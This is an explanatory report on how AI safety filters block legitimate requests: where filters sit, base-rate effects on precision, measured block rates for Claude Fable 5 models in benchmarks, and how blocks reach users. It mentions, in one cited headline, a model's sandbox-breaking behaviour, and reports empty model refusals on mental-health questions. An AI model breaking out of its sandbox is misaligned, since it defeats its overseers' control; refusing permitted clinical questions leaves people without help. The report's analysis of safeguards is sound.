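# Who bears the cost when AI safety filters block legitimate requests

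## What is a runtime filter, and when is a block a mistake?

A runtime filter automatically checks what people ask an AI model, or what the model answers, and can block either one while the system is in use. It is separate from the model's own judgement. Companies run these filters because training alone does not reliably keep a model from giving dangerous answers, such as help with a biological weapon. But the filters also block harmless requests, and each time someone loses an answer, time or money. Who loses what depends partly on where the filter sits and partly on what the company running it counts as an error.

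The provider is the company that makes the model and usually runs the filter, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is a business or public body that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The end user is the person who makes the request, often the deployer's customer. A block occurs when a filter stops a request or an answer, whatever the user sees. A wrongful block is a block of a legitimate request.

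Amazon calls its filters "guardrails", Microsoft calls them "content filters", and Anthropic calls them "safety classifiers". Many of these filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

### The path of a request

Suppose a patient comes home from a small operation and types into the clinic's chatbot, "My wound is bleeding through the dressing. How much blood is too much?" A nurse would answer this quickly. Several filters may check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the patient, and any of them can block the exchange.

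The clinic's own software receives the question first and adds the clinic's instructions, perhaps with a few pages on wound care. The clinic can run its own filter at this point. Under OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, deployers can use a free moderation tool or build a filter to suit their product. The team behind a trial of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, built its own. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes the team's model, which sorted everything users typed into on-topic and off-topic, and further checks on the answers before users saw them.

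Next the request goes to the provider, where an input filter may check it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this process for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Bedrock simultaneously checks the input against every policy the deployer has switched on. If any policy is triggered, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a message the deployer set up beforehand.

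If the question gets through, the model writes an answer and an output filter checks it. An answer that describes blood loss might trip a violence filter even though the question did not. Bedrock would then replace the answer with the prepared message. Some chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells deployers that a block can cut such an answer off partway.

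Other filters check the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, called an exchange classifier. It checks the question, then checks the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time in the context of the whole conversation. This could help the patient, since the question shows why the answer is about blood. The final system has two stages. The first uses little compute, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Only those exchanges can be blocked. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, less than 1% of those the first stage had passed on.

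A chatbot that can use tools, for instance to look up an appointment, has more places for a filter. Microsoft lets deployers put one on the user's input, the model's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The clinic may then check the answer once more before the patient sees it. If each of four filters wrongly blocked one harmless request in 2,000, and they erred on different requests, together they would block about one in 500.

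### Blocks and model refusals

The model can also decline a request itself, which is called a model refusal. When an input filter blocks a request, the model's judgement plays no part in the outcome. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses this difference to separate blocks from model refusals in safety tests, which often credit the filter with both. The filter in that study returns one fixed sentence and never queries the model, so its blocks are easy to count exactly. In one setting, the filter blocked 30 requests and the model refused 44, so the filter accounted for 41% of the total.

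Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both filter blocks and the model's own refusals. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that developers can tell them apart because a block arrives with a machine-readable marker, while a model refusal arrives as ordinary text. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses the clearer terms "system-level" and "model-level" refusal. End users rarely get this help. According to a guide on the developer site DZone, Amazon's default message for a blocked prompt is "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question", which reads like a statement about the model.

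A block doesn't show what the model can do. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built from logic puzzles, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give the puzzles to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would have greatly understated the model's ability.

A chatbot can also fail to answer a question without a filter blocking it. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic. The clinic had limited the chatbot to clinic-supplied material, and it could not answer 24 of the 192 questions. No safety filter was involved, though a caller would still have gone without an answer.

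### Scores and thresholds

Most filters produce a score for each kind of harm and block content that scores above a threshold. Sample code in Google's *Safety and content filters* asks a Gemini model for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and instructs the model to be as mean as possible. In the sample result, the answer scores 0.72 out of 1 for harassment. Google rates scores as negligible, low, medium or high, and this one is medium. The code sets the strictest threshold, which blocks anything rated low or above, so the user gets no answer. The same answer would have gone through if the threshold had been "high only".

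Companies' scores do not all measure the same thing, so a 0.7 from one company cannot be compared with a 0.7 from another. Google separates the probability that content is harmful from the severity of the harm. Google's *Safety settings* explains that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence more severe. The Gemini interface covered there blocks on probability alone. Microsoft's filters grade content by severity and, for text models, block at medium and above unless the deployer changes the setting. OpenAI's moderation tool gives scores from 0 to 1, but an answer in Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* points out that these "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

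A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. More detailed output from the filter can soften this tradeoff. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives a verdict, the policy category behind it and a confidence score, so an application can block a high-confidence case of cyber-abuse at once and send an uncertain case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a person. Escalation means passing a blocked request, or a complaint about one, to a person. Deployers can adjust some filters but not others. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent Gemini models.

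### Counting the mistakes

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Its flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags. Its precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. These three measures can differ widely for the same filter.

Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest.

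| | Harmful | Legitimate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 90 | about 500 | about 590 |
| Let through | 10 | about 999,400 | about 999,410 |

The false-positive rate is only 0.05%, or one legitimate request in 2,000, and the flag rate is 0.059%. But precision is about 15%, because 500 of the 590 blocked requests were legitimate.

This happens because harmful requests are so rare. A tiny share of a very large group can easily outnumber a large share of a tiny one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then:

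precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would make 900 correct blocks and still about 500 wrongful ones, so the wrongful share would fall to 36%. With 10 harmful requests, it would rise to 98%. In the original example, catching every harmful request would lower the wrongful share only slightly, to 83%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would lower it to 74%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance.

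A filter can have low precision and still be worth using. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case, in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence lets 99.9% of harmless ones pass. Only 47.4% of its interventions hit a real attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the burden an intervention imposes and the harm it prevents. A bank that calls a customer back before a large transfer can tolerate many more false alarms than one that cuts off routine calls. Because the true share of attacks is seldom known precisely, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values.

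Published figures are not always clearly identified as flag rates or false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues call their 0.05% a flag rate, the proportion of all queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful requests are very rare, so this inconsistency may matter little here. It matters more for a filter that receives many harmful requests, and a flag rate alone does not show how many of the blocked people had done nothing wrong.

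An average also doesn't show who is wrongly blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter had a false-positive rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. If 1,000 of the legitimate requests in the worked example were hard chemistry questions, and the filter blocked 26% of them, chemists would account for 260 of the 500 wrongful blocks but only a thousandth of the traffic.

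### Two meanings of a mistaken block

The worked example assumes that everyone agrees on which blocks are mistakes. In practice people mean two different things by the word.

The first is a filter that blocks content it was never meant to stop. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, to draft summaries from patients' notes at a London hospital trust. The default filter blocked prompts because it classed their language as violent, so the team had to set up a custom filter configuration. In an earlier study, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, the content filter on the same cloud service blocked 3 of 200 emergency-department notes. Everyone involved would call these blocks errors, since nobody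 intended a violence filter to stop doctors' notes.

The second is a filter that works as designed but turns away someone with a good reason to ask. This happens with dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might send the same words, and a filter has little other information to tell them apart.

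Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter firing on "out-of-scope" content. Dual-use biology is in scope, so blocking the vaccine researcher's request to its Fable 5 model counts as a success. As a precaution, Anthropic also blocks a band of content between dual-use and plainly harmless requests, which it thinks is very likely harmless. It calls this band a safety margin and counts blocks within it as false positives, even though they are deliberate. Microsoft takes a similarly narrow view in its troubleshooting advice, attributing blocks of legitimate content to an over-strict setting or a classifier error.

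The share of blocks that count as correct depends considerably on the definition chosen. If 200 of the ordinary requests in the worked example were replaced with 200 from vaccine researchers, and the filter blocked 180 of those as designed, the provider would count 270 of about 770 blocks as correct, or 35%. If the researchers' requests count as legitimate, only 90 of the same blocks would be correct, or 12%.

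Anthropic defends blocking dual-use work by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative to broad filters was to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months longer. That is a serious argument for the policy, but a researcher with a legitimate request still has no answer, so this report counts the block as wrongful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept that such researchers exist, since each runs a verification programme for the life sciences, in which users prove who they are and what they do and get looser filters in return.

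### What a wrongful block can cost

When a filter blocks a legitimate request, the deployer may lose money by paying for a request that produced nothing or paying engineers to work around the filter. The user may lose time waiting, rewording the question or finding a person to ask, and may get a worse answer, because some systems use a fallback, sending the blocked request to a less capable model. People whose work or way of writing repeatedly triggers filters may lose access to a service altogether. Blocks can also damage trust. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, but a patient who asked about a bleeding wound may well feel accused and may not ask the clinic's chatbot again.

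## How often do deployed filters block legitimate requests?

Filters rarely block ordinary requests, but they can block some kinds of legitimate work nearly every time. In a month of real traffic, one of Anthropic's filters flagged about one request in 2,000. A different Anthropic filter, on a model released five months later, blocked all 15 high-school biology questions in a small outside test. These results are compatible because the filters cover different subjects and few ordinary requests are about biology.

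Anthropic has published the most figures on how often its filters block legitimate requests. This is not evidence that its filters make more mistakes than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

### Filters against weapons of mass destruction

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that most people never ask about. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, a prototype refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version raised the refusal rate of the company's model, Claude, by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured this on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its chat service, so the increase was about 19 conversations.

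The published increase of 0.38 points was not statistically significant, but the data are as consistent with an increase of 0.76 points, twice that size, as with no increase.

The successor system's flag rate of 0.05% dates from January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic but doesn't block anything. The rate therefore doesn't reflect how people may reword and resend blocked questions once a filter is live.

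Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system, but the comparison is rough. The original system's 0.38 points cover only the refusals that the filter added to the model's own, while the new system's 0.05% covers every flagged request, including any that the model would have declined anyway. This means 87% may understate the improvement. But it may also overstate it, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of requests. If a typical conversation held five requests, 0.05% of requests would be about 0.25% of conversations, and the drop would be closer to a third.

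To some extent, developers choose in advance how often their filters will block legitimate requests. For earlier versions of the system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This rate shows how much inconvenience the developer was prepared to accept, but it holds only for traffic that resembles the sample.

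### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, because it considered the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to release without them. The filters covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

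The 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions flagged, and a session may contain one request or several hundred. The figure includes sessions in which the filter stopped what Anthropic meant it to stop, so it is not a false-positive rate.

Anthropic withdrew the model soon after launch and restored it in July with a new filter, which it acknowledged flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users were sure the model itself had got worse. An outside benchmarking group then showed that the model was unchanged and that the filter was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Wrongful blocks therefore probably became more common in July for people who write software.

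At launch, Anthropic's biology filter blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic retrained it in August, and in the company's testing the update cut biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model handles the request, by about 85% across its products. The update mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so a virologist may have noticed little change. The 85% figure mostly reflects everyday questions because it averages over everyone who asks about biology.

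Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported two figures from the company, 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% figure probably refers to the August change rather than a further cut, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1, describes the biology safeguards as the same ones the company deployed with Fable 5.

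Anthropic also changed its rules, which may explain part of the fall in cybersecurity interventions. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the system card describes as a change from Fable 5. Under Anthropic's definition, blocking such a request used to be correct, so allowing it could reduce the number of blocks even if the filter were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The card also reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin.

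The most recent figures are for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. These figures come from early testing in Anthropic's chat service, its coding tool Claude Code and its office-work tool Cowork. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

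Those three percentages hold a clue about which subject caused most of the blocks. Suppose that nearly all blocks concerned either cybersecurity or biology, and let c be cybersecurity's share under Fable 5.1. Then:

0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55

This gives c = 0.75, so about three in four blocks concerned cybersecurity. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, the estimate suggests that programmers and security staff, more than biologists, encountered most of the blocks in these products. This is because far more people use Claude to write code than to do biology, so an individual programmer was not necessarily more likely to be blocked than a biologist.

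If the successive cuts applied to the same users, cybersecurity blocks would now be at about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1, and biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch. The real numbers could be quite different, because the September cybersecurity figure covered only some users and the November figures come from early tests. The percentage cuts also don't show how many sessions are still blocked. A 55% cut could lower the rate from 4% of sessions to 1.8%, or from 1% to 0.45%. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that the system sends "many queries" on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

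### What outside testers found

Outside organisations measured Fable 5's filters around its launch, mostly by accident, because the filters kept interrupting their tests of the model's capabilities. The newsletter The Batch collected their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Test | Content | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% of tasks |
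| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many subjects | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | Two subjects the filters target | Nearly 100% |

Ordinary users would not have been blocked at these rates. Benchmark designers look for hard questions, often in science, and Artificial Analysis found that most of its fallbacks were on science questions. But in a benchmark, unlike in real traffic, the tester knows who is asking and why. Evaluators have a legitimate reason to ask exam questions, so nearly every block in the table was wrongful in the sense used here, though Anthropic would not count them all as mistakes.

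Vals AI, a company that tests models, also found that blocks affected scores on some tests much more than others. It scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On the company's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

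The GPQA scores also give a rough block rate. The 37.6-point gap between them comes from questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 got about 93% of the blocked questions right, the filter must have blocked about 40% of the test. The filters' effect is barely visible in the overall index.

A similar comparison is available for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic also offers to vetted users with looser filters, under the name Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, so any gap between their scores should come from the filters or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, according to Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. paddo notes that Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.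 The filters probably affected more than 5% of the tasks, since the fallback model would have solved some of those it received.

Anthropic's product page lists a smaller gap for the 5.2 models on a related benchmark of scientific tasks, 74.6% against 75.3%. This fits the reported fall in blocks, but the smaller gap could also be due to differences between the two benchmarks.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which is anonymous and undated, is the most detailed outside test of everyday questions. It took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. A script sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 when sent the same questions in the same way.

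| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one on why an environmental change might favour tall giraffes and another on which senses detect chemicals. Neither answer would help anyone build a weapon. These blocks match Anthropic's account of the launch filter, which blocked almost all biology, so the author probably ran the test before the August update.

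The 36% rate means little on its own because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The filter targets virology, and without the 15 virology questions the rate is 30% (32 of 105). The rate would probably have been near zero on a test with only mathematics questions and near 100% on one with only high-school biology questions.

The numbers for single subjects are more informative, but each rests on only the first 15 questions in a file, not a random sample. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, but the true rate could be as low as about 78%. The test's headline contrasts the high-school biology result with the lower rate for virology, implying that the filter is harsher on the school subject, but a gap that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The test does establish that the filter treated biology and mathematics very differently.

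The zero for computer security seems inconsistent with Vals AI's nearly 100% on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity filter may respond to code and practical tasks but ignore textbook questions about security, as the anonymous author also suggests. If so, it would probably have blocked a professional testing a company's network but not a student revising for a security exam.

### Guard models and stacked filters

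Many deployers use a guard model that someone else has trained and published. Papers on guard models often summarise performance with an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a filter that reads the internal signals of the model it protects. On benchmarks of text requests, the filter reached an average F1 of 0.836, close to the score of Qwen3Guard, a separate guard model.

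A filter's F1 score is a poor measure of how often it blocks harmless requests. On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, a filter with 95% precision and 74.6% recall has an F1 of 0.836 and wrongly blocks about 4% of the harmless requests. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests with 74.6% precision has the same F1 but wrongly blocks about 32% of the harmless ones. A deployer who chose between these filters by F1 could therefore end up with eight times as many wrongful blocks.

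Even wrongly blocking 4% of harmless requests would be terrible in ordinary use, because it would mean 40,000 wrongful blocks per million. Most filters probably do much better than that on real traffic, since benchmarks often include harmless requests deliberately worded to look harmful, which raises the measured rate. Benchmark rates are more useful as a warning about difficult cases, such as a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses.

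Many systems run several filters, and how often they wrongly block requests depends on how the developer connects them. If any one filter can block a request by itself, the system can wrongly block more requests than any single filter would. For example, if five filters each wrongly block 10% of some difficult set of requests and their errors are unrelated, together they block about 41% of the set (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If all five make the same mistakes, the total stays at 10%. Real filters probably fall in between, since many of them react to the same alarming words.

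Two filters can also work as a cascade, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, which blocks a request only if both stages flag it. A cascade wrongly blocks at most as many requests as the second stage would alone, and possibly fewer. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic, all of which would have been blocked if that stage could block requests directly. PGuard's developers propose a similar arrangement, in which their filter scores every request and a slower reasoning model judges the ones it flags.

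The number of filters in a product doesn't reliably predict how often it blocks legitimate requests. A cascade of two filters may produce fewer wrongful blocks than either filter alone, but a product that runs a provider's filter and a deployer's filter side by side will usually produce more.

### Other companies' filters

None of the figures above describes a filter from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. There is at least one outside figure for Microsoft, from the study of emergency-department notes, in which the content filter on its cloud service blocked 3 of 200 notes. Every note was legitimate, so the false-positive rate was 1.5%, but with so few notes the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 4%. Emergency notes also describe stabbings, overdoses and assaults far more often than most office documents do, so a law firm or a shop using the same filter should expect a different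 rate.

A single rate for Google, Microsoft or Amazon would also be harder to interpret than one for Fable 5, because deployers choose many of the filter settings. Google's adjustable filters block nothing on recent Gemini models until a deployer turns them on, and two businesses renting the same model from Amazon may have switched on different policies. It would be more useful for these companies to publish how many requests from a fixed, harmless set their filters block at each setting. Deployers could then see how a stricter threshold would affect their customers before choosing it.

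OpenAI's extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests are more similar to Anthropic's filters, since both apply to dual-use work in those fields. The natural comparison would be the share of sessions that each company's checks interrupt, among similar users over the same period.

### From requests to sessions and people

Even with such figures, a rate per request and a rate per session would not be directly comparable. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, and each request is an independent draw. The chance of at least one block in a session of 50 requests is:

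1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

The chance that a filter blocks at least one legitimate request rises to about 22% in a session of 500 requests, such as a long job for a coding agent. Blocks that are rare for single questions can therefore interrupt a good share of long jobs.

A rate per session can also be converted to a rate per request. If a filter fires in 5% of sessions and each session has 50 requests, the rate per request is about 0.1%, twice that of Anthropic's narrow weapons filter. If each session has only five requests, the rate is about 1%, or twenty times that of the narrow filter. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it how much more often the broad filters fired per request.

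Real blocks cluster among certain users, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. If the average were still 0.05% of requests, but every block fell on 1% of users who each sent as many requests as everyone else, those users would lose 5% of their requests, and 92% of their 50-request sessions would contain a block. The other 99% of users would never see one. Across all users, about 0.9% of sessions would contain a block, compared with 2.5% when blocks are spread evenly. Clustering thus lowers the share of sessions with a block while making the service close to unusable for a few people.

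There are signs that deployed filters block legitimate requests. In the logic-puzzle test described earlier, the block rate on Fable 5.1 was 97.5%, though the average across all users may have been different. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable 5 in Claude Code was switching to the fallback model. Other users reported that this could happen on their first message.

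A filter can fire that early because it checks more than the user's words. Hyrax (2026), a company that writes about software development, concluded from Famulare's report that the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of the standing instructions could set the filter off. This is a single case, reported second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible. A disease researcher's software may attach the same epidemiological terms to every request, including a greeting. Rewording the question would not help, because the trigger would be in text that the researcher didn't type and might never see.

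## What does the user receive when a filter fires?

When a filter blocks a request, the user may receive an error message, a blank reply, part of an answer, a polite refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The provider usually sends a signal to the deployer's software, and what the user sees depends on how the deployer built that software to respond. If the software doesn't handle the signal, the user may never learn that a filter was involved.

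### What the provider sends

Every reply from a web service carries a numeric status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a problem with the request. Software normally runs its error-handling code when it receives a 400, but treats a 200 as an ordinary answer. Providers return different codes when a filter blocks a request. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* and documentation from Google and Microsoft.

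| Interface | If the filter blocks the question | If the filter blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Code 200, marked "refusal", no text | Code 200, marked "refusal", sometimes with part of the answer |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Code 400 | Code 200, marked "content_filter", sometimes with part of the answer |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A "block reason" and no answer | Marked "SAFETY", with the text removed |
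| Gemini's Interactions interface | Code 400 | Code 400 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Marked "guardrail_intervened", with a message the deployer wrote | The same |

Microsoft's Azure returns an error when it blocks a question but reports success when it blocks an answer, so a deployer needs a separate check for each. The sample error for a blocked question reads "The response was filtered", which would confuse a user who saw it, because the filter had blocked the question before there was a response. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure answers without it, so the same question can be blocked one day and answered the next.

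Claude's signal usually includes a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and an explanation that the deployer can show the user. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can also trigger the "cyber" category. Sometimes the category and explanation are both blank, so deployers need their own message.

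### Errors and blank replies

An error is the easiest kind of block to notice, but users may misunderstand it. Many apps could reasonably show one message, such as "Something went wrong", for every error. That suggests a temporary fault, so the user retries the same words and probably gets the same result. Google's sample error is more useful because it mentions safety and includes a request to modify the input.

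Other companies' software may change the signal before it reaches the app. Kong makes gateways, programs that sit between an app and the model provider. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes how the gateway turns a Bedrock block into a 403 error, which means the server refuses the request. In its detailed mode, the gateway also passes on Amazon's assessment of the content. In another mode, it passes on only the message the deployer wrote.

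A blank reply gives the user even less information. When a filter blocks Gemini's answer on Google Cloud, it clears the text, and Google's sample code prints the word "None". An app that displays the text without checking whether the answer was blocked could show an empty speech bubble.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of models on 610 mental-health conversations, recorded empty refusals from Claude Opus 5 on 10 conversations (1.6%) and from Claude Fable 5 on three (0.5%). The same conversations failed again when the testers resent them. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' questions about patient care, while Fable 5's refusals concerned Alzheimer's disease and related topics. These rates are low, but a psychiatrist whose question was refused would have received nothing if their app ignored Claude's refusal signal.

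### Answers cut off midway

A filter can cut an answer off partway without any notice to the user. The provider sends the answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and the app adds each piece to the screen. If an output filter fires, the provider stops sending text and gives the reason in the last piece. An app that reads only the text misses the reason and treats the partial answer as complete.

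The patient with the bleeding wound might read, "Press firmly on the dressing for ten minutes. If the blood still soaks through, do not". The broken sentence at least shows that something is missing. If the filter cuts the answer after "ten minutes", it looks finished, and the patient doesn't know that the rest was about when to call an ambulance. Screen reader users may find such a cut even harder to notice.

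Microsoft tells developers to check the reason attached to each answer. Anthropic tells them to discard any partial text, but the user may already have read it and started to act on it. To follow this advice properly, an app would have to remove that text from the screen and explain why.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that deployers can choose between. In the default mode, Amazon Bedrock holds each piece of the answer until the filter has checked it, which delays the answer. In the other mode, Bedrock sends text immediately and checks it in the background, so the user may see content before the filter flags it and the answer stops.

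An app that checks why an answer ended may still miss that it was cut short. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that answers on Azure ended early when background filtering was on. The reason given was "stop", the marker for a normal ending, so the developer's app had no way to tell these answers from finished ones. Answers were complete in the default mode, and the problem appeared only when the model drew on the customer's own documents. This is a single report, and Microsoft may since have fixed the problem.

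### Generic refusals

Some deployers show users the same short apology for every block. Amazon Bedrock encourages this, because it has only one prepared message for blocked questions and one for blocked answers. The message in AWS's example, "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music," is clear because the guardrail forbids only that subject. A deployer that filters violence, insults, sexual content and several other subjects must write a message vague enough to fit them all.

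Infor, which makes business software, offers its customers AI models with Bedrock's filters. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* includes a sample reply with the text "Blocked due to policy violation." One field gives the category, violence, and another shows that the question, not the answer, triggered the filter. An app could use those fields to write a helpful message. If it shows only the text, the user is told that they broke a policy but not which one.

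A deployer can also create a block by mistake. Bedrock can mask personal data, replacing names and email addresses with placeholders and passing on the rest of the answer. But it marks both masked and blocked answers "guardrail_intervened", so an app that responds to this marker with an apology would discard usable masked answers. The deployer can tell the two apart only by turning on a detailed log, which AWS warns contains the original, unmasked data.

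Often the deployer can't tell where a refusal came from. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes an app for booking medical appointments and searching for jobs. The app kept replying "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", although Mujtaba had set the violence and self-harm filters to their least strict level. One person suggested turning off other filters. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying an older model or a new filter, or applying for looser filtering. Moving the app to another Microsoft data-centre region apparently solved the problem, but nobody established why.

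The model itself may have been refusing, since Mujtaba saw an ordinary sentence and Azure's filters normally report a block with an error or a marker. If so, changing the filters would not have helped. The people trying to book appointments had even less information, since they saw only the apology. None of these signals puts the user in touch with a person; the deployer has to arrange that separately.

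### Visible fallback

Anthropic's own apps usually give the user an answer from another model and explain the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app sends a blocked Fable 5 or 5.1 request to an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the new answer with that model's name. This is probably the best outcome for someone with a legitimate request, if the weaker model can do the work.

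The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another block if the original message is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

Editing the message doesn't help when the trigger is in a file, a search result or the app's memory of earlier conversations. Users learn from the notice that the model changed, but they may not be able to tell which text triggered the filter.

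Unless a business that builds on Claude sets up a fallback model, Claude returns a refusal signal and the business has to decide what to show the user. Anthropic advises businesses to write their own messages for this. Those that set up a fallback can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three of their own. If the fallback model is too busy, the user's request still ends in a refusal.

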